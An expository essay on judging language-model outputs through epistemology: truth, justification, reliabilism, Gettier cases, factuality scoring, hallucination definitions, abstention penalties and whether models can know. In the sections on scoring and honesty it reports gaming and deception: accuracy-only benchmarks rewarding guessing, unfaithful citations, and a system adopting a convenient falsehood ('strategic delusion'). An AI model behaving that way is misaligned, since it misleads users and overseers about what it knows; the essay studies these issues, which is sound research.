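# Judging whether language model outputs are true, justified and reliably produced

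## What is judged when an output is called true, justified or reliable?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People ask LLMs for dates, diagnoses and legal advice, and often act on the answers. Whether they should depends on the truth of the answer, the evidence for it, and the track record of whatever produced it. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief, had separate concepts for these properties long before language models existed, and people who evaluate models have adopted much of its vocabulary.

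An *output* is the text that a model returns to one prompt, and a *claim* is a single statement in an output that can be true or false. *Epistemic quality* is how good an output is as a source of true and well-supported belief, leaving aside its style and usefulness.

### How a model comes to write a sentence

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the basic operation as predicting the next token from the question and from the part of the answer that already exists. In symbols, the model assigns a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying conditional probabilities:

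$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The program generates text by computing the probabilities for the next token, drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text so far and repeating the process (*On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, 2025).

The probabilities come from training. The network predicts the next token in a piece of internet text, and a loss function (a formula that scores the error) penalises it according to how far its prediction is from giving the actual next token probability 1 and every other token 0. After many adjustments, the predictions come close to the statistics of the training text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) gives this account and adds that a network that becomes good at the task picks up useful abilities. But the penalty depends on which token came next in the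 text, even if the text was wrong. Developers add later rounds of training, some of which reward correct answers, but the loop that writes the sentence stays the same.

Readers can learn very little about how a model produced a sentence from how smooth and confident it sounds. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may be using a stored association between that author and that country, or only the Swedish sound of her name, and the output is the same either way. They re-examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. In 510 of them the model had probably relied on a shortcut like the Swedish-sounding name, and 365 concerned facts so obscure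 that memorisation was unlikely.

GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, so those proportions can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The method is more instructive than the counts. The answer "Sweden" alone doesn't show whether the model recalled a fact, guessed or used a shortcut, so Saynova and colleagues had to put the same question in several wordings. They counted a completion as confident if it stayed among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it turned up for only one. To isolate the shortcuts, they used invented people, about whom a model can't have memorised anything.

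### Knowledge as justified true belief

Epistemology usually starts from the idea that a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains each condition. A claim can be true even if nobody verifies it, as when a flipped coin lands heads and no one looks. Belief means outright commitment to a claim, which is more than thinking it likely. Justification is whatever makes it right to accept a claim, such as evidence, reasons or a reliable source. The definition includes justification because a belief can be true by luck. If William is sure, on no basis, that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he didn't know that it would.

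Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can meet the belief condition, but much evaluation can be done without settling the question. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes assessing outputs as knowledge claims, based on how they function for the people who receive them, without attributing mental states to the system. In one of its examples, a system with no access to tracking data outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday." The assertion is unjustified even if the package happens to arrive that day.

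Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, which he has never counted. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it. Yet it seems plain that he does not know it, because his evidence is about Jones's coins, while the conclusion is true because of his own. The argument depends on the premise, which Gettier states, that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. Few epistemologists now think that truth, belief and justification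 suffice for knowledge. A *Gettier case* is any case in which a belief is justified but true only by luck, so that it seems not to be knowledge.

### What the justification depends on

Smith can recite his reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether a believer must be able to do this for a belief to be justified. *Internalism* is the view that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, which usually means reasons the believer can find by reflection. If two people are exactly alike internally, then the same beliefs are justified for both. *Externalism* is the view that justification can also depend on facts the believer cannot access.

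The standard case against externalism is Laurence BonJour's, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour concludes that Norman is not justified, because from his own perspective the belief came from nowhere. Externalists can answer with an example from ordinary memory. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, describes someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has long forgotten it. This person could not defend the belief if asked, yet it seems harsh to call it unjustified for that reason.

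Goldman concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on its history. *Reliabilism*, the externalist theory he proposed, holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that mostly yields truths. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, but guesswork and wishful thinking don't. The theory leaves vague how often a process has to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above half the time but short of always, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman also notes that only a *type* of process has a success rate, which is important for testing machines. A single act of remembering is either right or wrong, so calling it 80% reliable means placing it in a class with other acts.

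*Warrant* has a technical sense and a loose one. Alvin Plantinga, in *Warrant*, uses the word for whatever, in sufficient degree, separates knowledge from mere true belief. On his theory, a belief has warrant when properly working faculties produce it in the kind of environment they suit, according to a design that succeeds in aiming at truth. Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, support the requirement of proper working with the example of an ageing forest ranger who can no longer hear his wind chimes but sometimes hallucinates them, occasionally while the wind is blowing. On those occasions he is right about the wind and his reasons look fine to him, but his faculties are not working properly. Writing about AI mostly uses the loose sense, in which warrant is graded support for a claim or recommendation.

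### Four things a verdict can be about

All these theories concern a person and one of that person's beliefs. With a language model, we could be assessing at least four different things, and people easily switch between them when they talk about a "reliable answer."

Suppose someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the model answers that it opened in March 1932. The *claim* is true because the bridge opened on 19 March of that year, and it would be true even if nobody had asked.

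The *whole output* may contain more than that. If the model adds that the longest span measures 530 metres, the output contains a true claim about the date and a false one about the span, which is 503 metres. The output then has no single truth value, and whoever scores it has to decide how to count the two claims.

The *process* is everything that led to the output: the model, the wording of the prompt, any search for documents, and the random draw of tokens. Goldman's detail applies here, because one correct date shows next to nothing about a process's success rate, and a process that is right nineteen times in twenty still gives some wrong answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that most current evaluation checks only whether outputs look right, and that judging the product alone is a "category error" because evaluation should judge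 the reliability of the pipeline. This overstates the matter for someone who needs one date, because they need that date to be true, however reliable the pipeline is. The argument is stronger in medicine and law, which are among the fields the paper is concerned with, because people there will rely on many later answers too.

Finally, we can judge the *belief that a reader forms*. A reader can misread 1932 as 1923, the year construction began, and form a false belief from a true claim. Another reader may have learned the date at school, so their belief is well founded whatever the model did. Readers also differ in what they know about the system, so one may be justified in believing an output that another accepts without good reason.

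### The bridge date, produced four ways

A model could produce the same sentence about March 1932 by recalling the date or by guessing it. "Recalled" and "guessed" are loose words for what happens in a network, but the sorting procedure of Saynova and colleagues gives them a usable meaning. A date is recalled if it rests on a stored association specific to that bridge and stays the same when the question is reworded. It is guessed if it is merely the right type of answer and changes with the wording.

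| Version | Is the date true? | What could a reader inspect? | How would the same process tend to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved: the date comes from a page that a search added to the prompt | Yes | A page that gives the date | Well, if the search finds sound pages and the model copies them correctly |
| Recalled: the date comes from associations formed in training | Yes | Nothing | Probably well for famous structures, worse for obscure ones |
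| Guessed: the date is one of many plausible dates | Yes | Nothing | Badly |
| Miscited: the output links to a page that does not give the date | Yes | A page that fails to support the claim | Unclear, since the link does not reveal where the date came from |

An evaluation that checks only the date gives all four versions full marks.

For an internalist, the retrieved version is the best justified of the four, because anyone can read the reason for the answer. But a page can support a date without having played any part in producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a human example: Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. She has a good reason for her belief, but it isn't why she believes it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*,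 make a similar distinction for models that search for documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation is correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the page. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found that about one in seven were unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The two figures come from different experiments and do not show a trend, but on either figure, a supporting page is weak evidence that the answer came from it.

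Internalists and externalists disagree about the recalled version. It offers no reasons to inspect, so an internalist would consider the bare sentence no better justified than Norman's hunch. A reliabilist will ask how often dates recalled in this way are right. If they nearly always are, the missing reasons need not matter, just as they need not for a person who has forgotten the evidence. The comparison with memory is imperfect. Goldman requires memory only to yield truths when its inputs were true, but he also requires the original belief to have been justified. His forgetful believer once weighed evidence, whereas next-token training involves no such weighing. A model that reproduces its sources perfectly will reproduce their mistakes, so how likely the recalled date is to be right depends partly on how accurate the training text was about bridges.

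No one disputes that the guess lacks reasons and comes from a process that would usually give a wrong answer. It shares only its truth with the other versions. But observers cannot easily recognise a guess, and an answer labelled "only a guess" may not be one. In Colin Radford's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a quiz contestant called Albert gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, which suggests that he learned these dates once and never forgot them. A model can likewise hedge a date that it learned firmly in training, or state a real guess without a hedge.

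In the miscited version, the model may still have either recalled or guessed the date. The false citation adds a second claim, usually implicit, that the linked page gives the date. The output as a whole is therefore partly false even though the date is true. A pipeline may be reliable about dates but not about links, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

It also puts the reader in Smith's position. Suppose a reader has found this system's citations sound in the past and does not open the link. The reader reasonably but falsely believes that the page says March 1932, and concludes from this that the bridge opened in March 1932, which is true. That conclusion is arguably justified, but it is right only by luck. A more careful reader who opens the link and finds no date there may well drop a true belief.

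## How is the truth of an output scored?

An evaluator can score the answer to a short factual question by comparing it with a *reference*, or *ground truth*, which is the answer or body of text that the evaluator treats as correct. To score a longer output, the evaluator has to split it into claims, discard whatever is neither true nor false, choose a reference to check the remaining claims against, label each claim, and combine the labels into a score. Every step allows more than one reasonable choice, so two careful evaluators can give the same text very different scores.

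### From a paragraph to a percentage

Suppose a model writes: "The Sydney Harbour Bridge is a steel arch bridge that opened in March 1932. Its longest span measures 530 metres. No visitor should miss the view." The span is wrong (it is 503 metres), and the last sentence is a recommendation. An evaluator who treats each sentence as one claim and drops the recommendation finds one true claim and one false, for a score of 50%. Another evaluator splits the first sentence into three claims: the bridge is made of steel, it is an arch bridge, and it opened in March 1932. Three of the four claims are then true, so the score is 75%. Separating the month from the year would raise it to 80%.

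*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI systems, recommends judging each claim separately but in the context of the claims before it. A phrase like "its longest span" is unclear without the previous sentence, and an evaluator who looks at one claim at a time will miss contradictions between claims. The paper also suggests using one process to identify what a text claims and another to judge whether those claims are true. All the graders then judge the same list of claims, so any disagreement between them is about facts.

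It can be hard to work out what even one sentence claims. Evans and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. They would score both readings and weight each by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way. If nine in ten listeners think of height, the sentence scores 0.9.

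The sentence-level score is 50% if an evaluator discards the recommendation about the view, which seems harmless, and 67% if the evaluator keeps it and marks it true because nothing contradicts it. Other statements are harder to classify. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal paper on regulating generative AI, gives the example of a claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the Parisian tiger to extinction, and classes it as unverifiable. No such animal existed, so an evaluator could call the claim false, or could drop it because no source discusses it. Dropping it seems worse, because a model's score would then not fall when it invented things that nobody has written about.

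The choice of reference matters most for obscure claims. HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model should have learned in training, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits may count as unsupported. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes two of its tests. PreciseWikiQA consists of short questions that the model has to answer from memory. A language model, which makes errors of its own, grades each answer against a reference answer. LongWiki requires long answers and measures both their factual support and how much information they contain. Without the second measure, a model could get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence.

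Suppose an output contains ten claims and nine are true. It scores 90% if the evaluator reports the share of true claims, but it fails if the evaluator requires every claim to be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the strict rule in the formal analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but add that counting degrees of error would be natural for something like a biography. The gap between the two rules grows with the length of the output. If each claim independently has a 0.99 chance of being true, an output of ten claims is free of error with probability $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$, and an output of a hundred claims with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. Errors in real outputs probably cluster, so these figures are only a guide.

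Scoring by claim, however, rewards padding. Adding ten obvious truths to the ten-claim output raises its score from 90% to 95% without correcting its one false claim. Evans and colleagues note this incentive and suggest combining several metrics. They also worry that in a plain average, many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. One remedy is to give each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and measure how bad it is as $(1-\text{accuracy})^a$. Four claims of accuracy 0.75 are together as bad as one complete falsehood when $a=1$, but only a quarter as bad when $a=2$.

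How results are aggregated can also change which model scores best. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models name software packages that do not exist, based on nearly 40,000 responses from each model. Of the package names that GPT-5.4-mini produced, 5.02% were invented, the highest rate of the five, though not significantly different from two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.63%. But by the share of responses with an invented package, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 2.15%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 3.39%. This is mainly because GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts, and refusals lower the rate per response. A programmer deciding whether to trust a package name needs the rate per name.

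### Factual errors, departures from a document, and "hallucination"

A claim can be wrong about the world, or it can conflict with a document that the user supplied. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a brochure that misprints the bridge's 503-metre span as 530 metres. A summary that repeats the misprint matches the brochure but is false. Correcting the figure would make the summary true but put it in conflict with the brochure. RAGTruth, another of the tests in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, measures whether summaries, answers about a passage, and text written from data agree with the supplied material. A high score means that the model kept to that material, which may be wrong. Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is the same kind of comparison.

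Researchers use *hallucination* for both kinds of failure, and sometimes for other faults too. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are *intrinsic* if they contradict the prompt and *extrinsic* if they contradict the training data or the outside world. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, an intrinsic error because the word was in the prompt. Li and colleagues extend the term to flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) applies it to answers a model gives when it should have abstained. In one of the paper's tests, the model gets 100 questions with no supporting text and only abstaining is scored as correct, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination.

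| Answer about the span | Is it true? | Does it match the supplied document? | Definition that makes it a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 metres, repeating the brochure's misprint | No | Yes | A plausible falsehood |
| 503 metres, against the brochure | Yes | No | A departure from the supplied text |
| 503 metres, with no brochure, in a test that requires abstaining | Yes | There is no document | An answer without evidence |

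Researchers who agree on a definition may still calculate hallucination rates from different totals. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) defines the rate as the share of *answered* questions that the model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, evidently uses another total in its knowledge test AA-Omniscience. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly, the best result at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. These cannot both be shares of all the questions. The second figure makes sense if it covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and means that it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of those and declined the rest. On that reading, it answered a little under 39% of all the questions wrongly, and its hallucination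 rate by the paper's definition would be about 40%.

### Truthfulness and honesty

None of these scores reveals whether a false claim was a mistake or a lie. Evans and colleagues call a system *truthful* if what it states is true, and *honest* if it states only what it believes:

$$\text{Truthful: for every } S,\ \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Honest: for every } S,\ \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{believes}(S)$$

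Their definitions describe the ideal. In practice, they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. In ordinary speech, honesty roughly means not saying what the speaker believes is false. Their definition is a little stricter because it also rules out flatly asserting something the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves, such as a guess presented as fact. A system that picked up the wrong span from its training text and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A system that states 503 while taking it to be wrong is dishonest, even though the figure is correct.

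Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness rather than honesty as a standard, partly because an evaluator can check it without settling what, if anything, the system believes. They also point out that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Responsibility can also be hard to assign in a complex system. They compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, where we might say that the company lied even though she did not.

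But nobody can state only truths, and penalising a system for an error that no one could have spotted at the time seems unfair. So they propose that systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. One way to establish negligence is to compare a system's statement with what other systems say in the same situation. They concede that this fails when all the systems in a field have the same incentives and make the same false statement, as sales assistants from competing shops might.

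A system that never outputs anything satisfies both definitions. A usable score must therefore give credit for answers, count errors, and assign some value to "I don't know".

### What a wrong answer should cost

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer earns zero. The same holds for any question where some answer has a chance of being right, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

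They propose to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the evaluator picks. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering beats declining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. So answering has a higher expected score than declining only when confidence is above the threshold. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. With 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, so declining is better. With 90% confidence, it is $0.9-0.1\times 3=+0.6$. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the later journal version.) Setting $t=0$ removes the penalty, and the score becomes ordinary accuracy.

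In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives the results when the questions included no information about scoring. The share correct and the score with a penalty of 1 are the published figures, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

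| Model | Share correct | Share wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 | about −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.05 | about −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 | about −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 | about −0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 clearly ranks last by accuracy. When the scoring subtracts a point for each error, it moves slightly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4, because it declined to answer about a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and that this is not a controlled comparison of the models. The change in ranking is a more lasting result than the scores, which newer models have made outdated.

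They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the share of wrong answers from 0.28 to 0.09 but also lowered the share of correct ones from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method, but one who deducts a point per error would adopt it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tried. These included a penalty of zero, for which the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

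But telling the models the rule did not make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-checking, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. To follow such a rule, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a method that reduces errors. It does not show how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers chasing those scores, and the argument for that link rests on incentives. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the earlier stage of training on next-word prediction. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their theorem implies that a model with only this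 training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product because, as OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes, a model can abstain.

There is a case for keeping some tests that do not announce a penalty. These tests are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out useful partial answers, such as knowing that a birthday falls in autumn without knowing the date.

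*PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models abstain when they should by asking about terms and entities that do not exist. Across its six core models, the share of made-up answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The rate was 33.4% for questions about what an invented concept meant, compared with 16.2% for questions about whether it existed. The models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate of made-up answers may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

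A *risk-coverage curve* helps to show whether a model abstains on the right questions or just abstains often. The evaluator varies how readily the model abstains and plots the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered. If the model abstains at random, the curve is flat, because the remaining answers are no more accurate than before. The error rate falls as the model abstains more only if it tends to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* uses this method on 700 test questions and summarises each curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. The evaluator then does not have to decide in advance how heavily to penalise errors.

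### Agreement with a reference and truth

All these scores measure agreement with a reference, and Li and colleagues object that this is not the same as truth. They argue that accuracy, in the legal and technical sense, is consistency with a "ground truth" dataset fixed beforehand, whereas truth is contested and depends on context. Some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, have no settled answer to put in the dataset. Other answers can become outdated. For example, someone may register a package name that a model invented, so a list of real packages needs a date. Whether an answer is right can also depend on what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, an error that a grader cannot detect from the question and answer alone.

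A more radical objection concerns what "true" could mean for a language model. On the *correspondence theory*, a sentence is true if it fits the facts. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, instead apply *inferentialism* to language models. This is Robert Brandom's theory that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning and from the norms of the people who use it. They hold that truth in these models is "relative to the training data" and propose a *consensus theory* of truth for them, based partly on the stage of training where people rank a model's answers. Roughly, a model's sentence would be true if it fits what the relevant texts and people agree on.

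This may describe how models work, but it is a poor standard for scoring them. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, repeated the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The sentence fits much human writing, but it is false. Readers will take a model's English sentence in its ordinary sense, however the model produced it, and an evaluator can score it in that sense. Evans and colleagues assume only that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which philosophers with different views of truth can accept. The inferentialist reading is a stronger objection to treating a factuality score as a measure of what the model itself *takes* to be true.

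The objection that references are contested and dated is harder to dismiss, but scoring can still be useful. Evaluators need some reference to label claims, and naming it lets others check the score. If an evaluator reports that 90% of an output's claims agree with Wikipedia as it stood on a given day, another person can repeat the comparison and look for entries that are wrong. Because references can be wrong, Evans and colleagues would treat many verdicts as provisional and keep re-examining them. They suggest penalising overconfidence on questions that evaluators cannot settle. A model would lose credit for flatly stating that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but not if it added that many people disagree. Scoring this way relies less on the reference, but it no longer measures truth alone.

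A checkable reference can still be wrong. If it gives the span as 530 metres when the true figure is 503, a model that answers correctly loses a point. Correcting that entry requires a better source, which may not exist. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions, but they expected this to change. When a model understands a subject better than its evaluators do, they may mark down every claim they cannot verify, and users then lose the benefit of the model's better understanding. If the evaluators accept such claims instead, the model could state falsehoods on that subject without losing a point.

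## Can a language model believe or know what it says?

Some judgments about an output, such as whether the model is being honest or knows what it states, depend on whether the model believes the output. Researchers use "know" in several senses when they write about models, and a model can know a fact in one sense but not in another.

### Five definitions of knowledge

A common test credits a model with knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the result can depend on the wording. A model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It is also unclear how much else the model must get right. Can it know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami? To make such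 questions testable, *Defining Knowledge* adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models.

Most of the definitions need an account of belief. On theirs, a model *believes* a claim if it gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives, so Berlin has to beat Hamburg and Munich. A stricter condition, *belief⁺*, has three parts:

1. The model believes the claim $p$.
2. The model believes every claim $q$ that follows logically from $p$.
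3. The model believes no claim $q$ that implies that $p$ is false.

In the *true belief* definition, a model knows a claim if the claim is true and the model believes⁺ it. Fierro and colleagues take this definition from Crispin Sartwell, who thought that a lucky guess is not a belief, so knowledge needs no separate justification condition. The *justified* definition uses ordinary belief and also requires that the model, or the way it reached the claim, be partly interpretable. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that the model can give a rationale.

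The *sui generis* ("of its own kind") definition treats knowledge as basic, so a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", a store of known claims. Linda Zagzebski's *virtue* definition requires a true belief caused only by a concern for truth. The *predictive* definition, attributed to J. L. Austin, requires that the model probably knows, in the true-belief sense, both the claim and the relevant claims that follow from it.

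Fierro and colleagues give a protocol for each definition and illustrate some of them by asking whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, knows that platypuses are mammals.

| Definition | How to test it | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Measure confidence in the claim, in a sample of its consequences, and in claims that conflict with it | No |
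| Justified | Measure confidence, then trace the claim to training text that states it or check the reasoning that leads to it | Yes |
| Sui generis | No recommended test, because on the simplest reading a model knows whatever it states | Yes, trivially |
| Virtue | Trace the claim to reliable text, and show that the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text | Not tested |
| Predictive | As for true belief, but with probabilities and only for relevant consequences | Yes |

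Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that they have soft, woolly fur but no hair, which passed a check on one consequence of being a mammal, having hair or fur. It then answered "no" when asked whether mammals lay eggs and "yes" when asked whether platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues combine these two answers into the claim that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. This implies that platypuses are not mammals, so the third part of belief⁺ fails.

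Fierro and colleagues tested the justified definition by asking the model to explain its answer step by step. It listed the features of mammals, noted that platypuses are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk, mentioned their unusual traits, and concluded that they are mammals. Fierro and colleagues judged the steps correct and counted this as knowledge, though the printed steps may not have had anything to do with the original answer. They argue that the model also knows the fact in the predictive sense, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals and so rarely leads to a wrong prediction.

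Fierro and colleagues did not run the virtue protocol, and it is unclear what would count as a model being moved by truth. One suggestion is to look inside the network for separate mechanisms of recalling and guessing, which would be an internal version of the sorting that Saynova and colleagues did with reworded questions. But evidence that the model recalled the claim from a sound source looks much like a justification. Fierro and colleagues accept that the virtue and justified definitions may then be equivalent.

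### Does the platypus example show a contradiction?

The verdict of "no" depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a statement about every mammal. With $M$ for "is a mammal" and $E$ for "lays eggs", the argument is:

$$\forall x\,(M(x)\rightarrow\neg E(x)),\quad E(\text{platypus})\quad\Rightarrow\quad \neg M(\text{platypus})$$

People rarely mean a sentence like "birds fly" to hold without exception, and they accept it even though they know penguins don't fly. Linguists call such sentences *generics*. If the model's answer was a generic, it doesn't contradict the existence of egg-laying mammals.

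The published outputs favour this reading. In its step-by-step explanation, Llama-3 wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals", and that monotremes, the group platypuses belong to, are egg-laying mammals. This doesn't prove that the earlier "no" was a generic statement, since a model can contradict itself from one prompt to the next. Asking whether *any* mammal lays eggs would have been a better test.

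Even on the strict reading, the model may not believe the one claim that would violate the third condition. The researchers made that claim by joining two separate answers from the model. Belief here means high confidence, and a model can be highly confident in each of two claims without being highly confident that both are true. If belief requires a confidence of 0.75 and the model has 0.8 in each answer, its confidence in the combination could be as low as 0.6, which is too low to count as belief.

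The second condition is a bigger problem, because any claim has infinitely many consequences. "Platypuses are mammals" implies "platypuses are mammals or the Moon is made of cheese", and any other sentence could replace the one about the Moon. It also implies every logical truth, including those too long for anyone to read. No person believes all of these consequences, so if the condition is read literally, nobody has ever known anything in the true-belief sense. Failing to meet it therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person.

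Sartwell seems to have required much less than belief⁺, which requires someone to believe all the logical consequences of a claim. In the passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, he writes that someone can't believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and have no related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large enough sample of consequences, which is sensible, but passing that test shows less than the definition requires. The predictive definition is closer to what a sample can show, if the evaluator can say which consequences are relevant. Its formal version still refers back to the true-belief definition, so the impossible condition has to be relaxed there too.

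Two of the philosophical labels are also unreliable. Fierro and colleagues credit Robert Nozick with the justified-true-belief definition and write that Gettier challenged it. But Gettier's article appeared in 1963, and Nozick set out a different theory in *Philosophical Explanations* in 1981. His theory drops the justification condition and requires instead that the belief track the truth, which roughly means that the person would hold it if it were true and would not if it were false. Timothy Williamson does deny that knowledge can be broken down into belief plus further conditions, but in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) he also maintains that only truths can be known. The formal appendix to *Defining Knowledge* drops this rule for the sui generis definition, so objections to that definition are not necessarily objections to Williamson's view.

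### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| Question and answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do LLMs have knowledge now? Yes | 11% | 34% |
| Do LLMs have knowledge now? No | 54% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? Yes | 24% | 55% |
| Could they in theory? No | 33% | 21% |

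The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and they were judging the models of 2024. The sample had roughly 53 philosophers, so each one accounts for nearly two percentage points.

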